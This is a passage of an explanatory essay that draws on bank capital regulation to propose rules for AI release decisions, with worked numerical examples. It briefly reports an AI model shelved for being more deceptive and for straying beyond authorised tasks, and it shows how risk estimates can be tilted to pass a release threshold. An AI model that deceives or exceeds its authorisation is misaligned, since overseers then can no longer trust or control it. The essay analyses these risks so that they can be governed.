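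The Committee later replaced both VaR figures with a 97.5% expected shortfall, which also uses stressed data and includes losses beyond the cutoff. Banks must now allow for the time it takes to sell an asset, up to 120 days for the hardest to sell. UBS had assumed it could sell its mortgage securities within a month. If daily returns are independent, extending the period from 10 days to 120 multiplies the risk by the square root of 12, or about 3.5.

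Banks can also lose permission to use a failing model. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), the American version of the rules makes a standard calculation the default, and a trading desk may use its own model only if supervisors approve it in advance and it passes tests every quarter.

The leverage ratio ignores risk estimates altogether:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital / total exposure

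The international leverage limit requires banks to hold Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, equal to at least 3% of their total exposure. Under that limit, UBS's $50 billion of super senior CDOs would have needed $1.5 billion of capital, however little they added to VaR. American regulators tried a leverage limit in 1981, then moved to risk-based rules, partly because a limit that treats all assets alike discourages banks from holding safe ones. They returned to leverage limits after the crisis. According to *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018), this was partly because of evidence that the largest banks had exaggerated their capital strength under the risk-based rules.

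The output floor limits how much a bank can save by using its own models. Its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard calculation gives. Suppose the standard calculation gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion, and with an 8% requirement it holds $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion. If it shaves its own figure to $40 billion, it gains nothing. (The floor applies to the bank's total across all kinds of risk, so a very low figure for one business can still pass if the others are high.)

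### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Eighteen years after the crisis, the United States has not yet adopted the last of these reforms. In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed to replace VaR with expected shortfall and to introduce a standard calculation as a fallback for market risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). The proposal would also end the use of banks' own models for credit risk. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calls this the largest departure from the international standard and says it makes American banks hold more capital than their foreign peers. If the agencies adopt the change, low default estimates like those Plosser and Santos found will no longer reduce a large American bank's capital requirement.

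For trading risk the proposal does almost the opposite. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against it, points out that it drops the floor and uses the standard calculation as a cap instead (Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*). The difference is easy to see if the standard calculation gives $100 billion and, for simplicity, each rule applies to trading risk alone:

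| Bank's own model | With the 72.5% floor | With the proposed US cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $72.5 billion | $50 billion |
| $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| $130 billion | $130 billion | $100 billion |

Under the cap, a bank's model can lower its requirement but cannot raise it above the standard figure. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that the largest American banks must currently calculate their risk-based requirements in two ways and meet the stricter result. The proposal leaves only one calculation. Barr thinks the banks could easily keep doing both, and that doing so would be valuable because the two methods assess risk differently.

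Together, the proposals would lower the core capital requirements of the largest banks by about 2.4%, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Barr puts the cut at 4.8% once planned changes to stress tests are included. Bowman replies that excessive requirements for low-risk activities have restricted credit and pushed business towards less regulated firms. She told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). The March proposal set no compliance date, and Bautzer and Wilkes warn in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that risk teams will struggle to get resources without one.

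The agencies had already loosened the leverage ratio in November 2025. The rule's stated purpose, according to the OCC, is to make the ratio a backstop "rather than a frequently binding constraint". The change lowered the Tier 1 requirement by 28%, or $219 billion, at the banking subsidiaries of the largest groups, but by only 1.4% for the groups as a whole, where risk-based rules still bind. Barr (2025) objected in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* that a weaker leverage ratio gives banks more reason to game the risk-based rules.

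The European Union's new market-risk rules start on 1 January 2027, after several postponements. The European Commission had used up its power to delay them, so it adopted a multiplier that lets banks offset any resulting increase in capital for three years (MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026)). It wanted to give European banks a "level playing field" with foreign competitors, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. The UK waited for clarity about American plans. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's January 2026 timetable, most of its rules start in January 2027, and those for banks' own market-risk models start a year later. In both the EU and the UK, the output floor rises in stages to 72.5% in 2030.

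Regulators agreed on these rules together but have since weakened or delayed several of them, often because they feared that other countries would be more lenient. AI developers give a similar reason for loosening their own commitments.

### Do blunt limits reward riskier assets?

A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. Suppose a bank funds itself at 3.5% and can buy either a bond that pays 4% or a loan that pays 7%. Each $100 holding needs $3 of capital, but the bond earns $0.50 a year and the loan $3.50, before any defaults. A bank at its leverage limit can earn more from the same capital by swapping bonds for loans.

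Choi and colleagues tested whether banks do this. They compared 15 large American banks subject to the new leverage rule with the 18 next largest, which were exempt. After regulators settled the details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, mostly because the covered banks bought riskier securities. They did not shift towards riskier loans. Their risk of failure did not clearly rise, because those closest to the limit also raised more capital, but it did not clearly fall either.

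British data are more favorable to the rule. *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom* (2023) found that banks under a leverage ratio did not take on riskier assets and borrowed slightly less than similar banks without one. The cost of insuring their debt against default also fell relative to that of the other banks. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) finds in a theoretical model that a leverage ratio encourages some extra risk, but that the additional capital should more than make up for it.

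The critics are right about the incentive, but the evidence suggests that its effect is modest when risk-based rules also apply, which is a reason to keep both kinds of rule.

### Rules for an AI release

AI developers have no capital requirement that a regulator could raise when estimated harm goes up, so a rule for AI must specify which figure counts and what the developer has to do when that figure is too high.

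The developer should fix its risk threshold before anyone knows the results. Ziosi and colleagues write that in standard risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable while it is still planning the assessment. The developer should also decide in advance how it will summarise the estimate and how many estimates it will commission, because an assessor could otherwise use either choice to get a result below the threshold. Fixing all this in advance takes almost no effort, but only the estimate itself can then be adjusted, so the developer needs other rules as well.

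The release decision should use an upper bound on the risk rather than the mean or best guess, much as stressed VaR and expected shortfall make banks consider bad outcomes. This gives developers a reason to gather better evidence, because reducing uncertainty lowers the bound. But overstating certainty also lowers it, so someone would have to check the width of the experts' ranges against their past accuracy. The support for this rule is mostly arithmetic, and the banks' experience offers little proof that it improves decisions.

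A second risk model, built by people outside the developer, could serve as the equivalent of the regulators' standard calculation. The developer would use its own estimate or 72.5% of the outside estimate, whichever is higher. If the developer's model failed its tests, only the outside estimate would count. This rule has the best evidence behind it. When two German banks assessed the same borrower, the one with capital at stake tended to give the lower risk estimate, and rechecks were part of the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Bank regulators chose 72.5% as a compromise, and the figure has no special merit for AI, so a developer and its reviewers would have to choose their own.

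The developer should not change its risk model while an estimate is above the threshold, unless someone independent approves the change. JPMorgan adopted a new VaR model while it was in breach of a risk limit, and the new model ended the breach. When a developer does change its risk model, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a time and show both results to the people who decide on the release. Both rules address what went wrong at JPMorgan, but they rest largely on that one case. The drawback is that a developer may have to hold back a release because of a worse risk model when a better one is available.

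Some limits should apply regardless of the estimate. Jackson and colleagues cite an argument for combining probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events, and compare such limits to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. An AI developer might never publish the weights of a model above a certain level of hacking ability, or might release every new model to a small group of customers first. The UBS case supports this kind of rule, since a simple ceiling on super senior CDOs would have worked even though VaR failed.

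The criticism of the leverage ratio also applies to limits on AI developers. If a law capped the computing power a developer could use for training, the developer would have more reason to get dangerous abilities out of less computing power. If it restricted only public releases, the developer could keep using the model internally without the same safeguards. A limit should therefore apply as close to the harm as possible and be used alongside a risk estimate.

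Jackson and colleagues also describe thresholds that trigger a specific response, such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. Naming the response in advance makes it harder to negotiate once a launch date is near.

### How AI companies' commitments have held

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to hold itself to a commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, arguing that if it paused, less careful competitors would set the pace.

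That may be true, but the timing was awkward, because the company had admitted earlier that month that one of its thresholds was getting harder to apply. Outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company drops as it becomes more likely to constrain it. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

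The critics are right that the old promise was stronger, but Anthropic might not have kept it when tested. The company at least changed it openly and added published Risk Reports. Anthropic needed only its own approval to make the change, whereas a bank that finds its capital requirement too costly has to persuade a regulator to lower it.

In a more encouraging case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

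OpenAI gave up the flagship release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors were close behind, which is good evidence that a company can keep to its internal standards under commercial pressure. The delay may have been a matter of weeks, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI would have held back a model that narrowly failed. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not base the decision on an estimate of harm.

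Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants governments to impose limits that companies struggle to impose on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause but proposes a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

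The power to block training would resemble a bank supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use a failing risk model, except that the bank can switch to a standard calculation and a blocked developer would have no equivalent. The waiting period would apply regardless of the risk estimate, as a leverage ratio does. Both measures would bind competitors equally, at least within one country, which answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

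David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example by adding costs that small rivals cannot bear. The concern is reasonable when the leader of a large AI company proposes the rules. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% from one with $200 million. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers, although a small company could also build a dangerous model. Sacks's objection is a reason for people without a stake in Anthropic to write the details, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would fail.

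### A worked release decision

In the invented cyber example, attacks cause an estimated $48 million of damage a year without AI and $168 million with it, an uplift of $120 million. Suppose the developer has decided in advance to allow at most $50 million of added annual harm. The estimated uplift exceeds that limit, so the developer may not release the model yet. It can add safeguards, but they would have to remove at least 58% of the uplift.

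Or it can bias the estimate downward. Taking 10% off each of the eight inputs reduces the uplift to $25 million, as in the earlier example, and the model passes easily. The fixed threshold would stop managers from raising the limit to $125 million after seeing the unbiased figure, but it does not stop anyone from lowering the inputs.

To compare the other rules, suppose past experience shows that about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of two of the true uplift, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An upper bound with a 10% chance of being too low is then 2.43 times the best estimate. The honest estimate gives a bound of $292 million. The tilted one gives $61 million, which is still just high enough to stop the release. If the assessor claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.5 instead of two, the tilted estimate's bound would fall to $42 million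 and the release would pass.

Now suppose an outside team estimates the uplift at $140 million. The floor is 72.5% of that, or $101.5 million, which replaces the developer's own estimate of $25 million. To pass, the developer would need an outside estimate of $69 million or less.

Honest estimates also vary, so every rule sometimes releases a dangerous model or blocks an acceptable one. This table gives the chance of each mistake when the dangerous model's true uplift is $120 million and the acceptable model's is $30 million. In the middle column, the developer's estimates for the dangerous model centre on $25 million instead of $120 million. The two teams' errors are independent.

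| Rule | Dangerous model released, honest estimate | Dangerous model released, tilted estimate | Acceptable model blocked, honest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's best estimate | 10% | 84% | 23% |
| Best estimate with outside floor | 2% | 18% | 32% |
| Developer's upper bound | 0.5% | 39% | 71% |
| Upper bound with outside floor | 0.1% | 8% | 74% |

The outside floor offers the better trade-off here. It cuts the chance of a tilted release from 84% to 18% and blocks acceptable models only somewhat more often. The upper bound works very well when the developer is honest, but it blocks most acceptable models and is weaker against tilt. These results depend on the outside team making different mistakes from the developer's. If both teams used the same experts and benchmarks and made identical errors, the floor would add nothing to an honest estimate.

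The developer might instead accept the $120 million result and then propose a new risk model that gives $45 million. If the two models were run side by side, the developer would have to explain the $75 million difference, and the rule against changes during a breach would keep the new figure out of the decision until someone independent approved it. That wait would prove unnecessary if the new model was right.

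The cost of a delay depends on the AI model. If each week costs the developer and its customers $5 million, waiting six weeks for an outside estimate costs $30 million. Suppose the estimate leads the developer to add safeguards that cut the uplift from $120 million to $50 million a year. The $70 million annual saving would cover the cost of the delay in about five months. At $20 million a week, that would take almost 21 months, and by then a newer AI model would probably have replaced this one. A developer should therefore accept long delays mainly when the harm could be irreversible or much larger than that of ordinary cybercrime.

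A fixed limit on early access is also expensive if the estimate is right. Suppose the developer may serve only a tenth of its customers for the first three months, and that attackers' access falls in the same proportion. If use by all customers is worth $5 million a week, the limit prevents $27 million of harm but costs about $59 million in delayed use. If the true uplift is ten times the estimate, the same limit prevents $270 million of harm, and the developer has a chance to discover its mistake before the other nine-tenths of its customers get the model.
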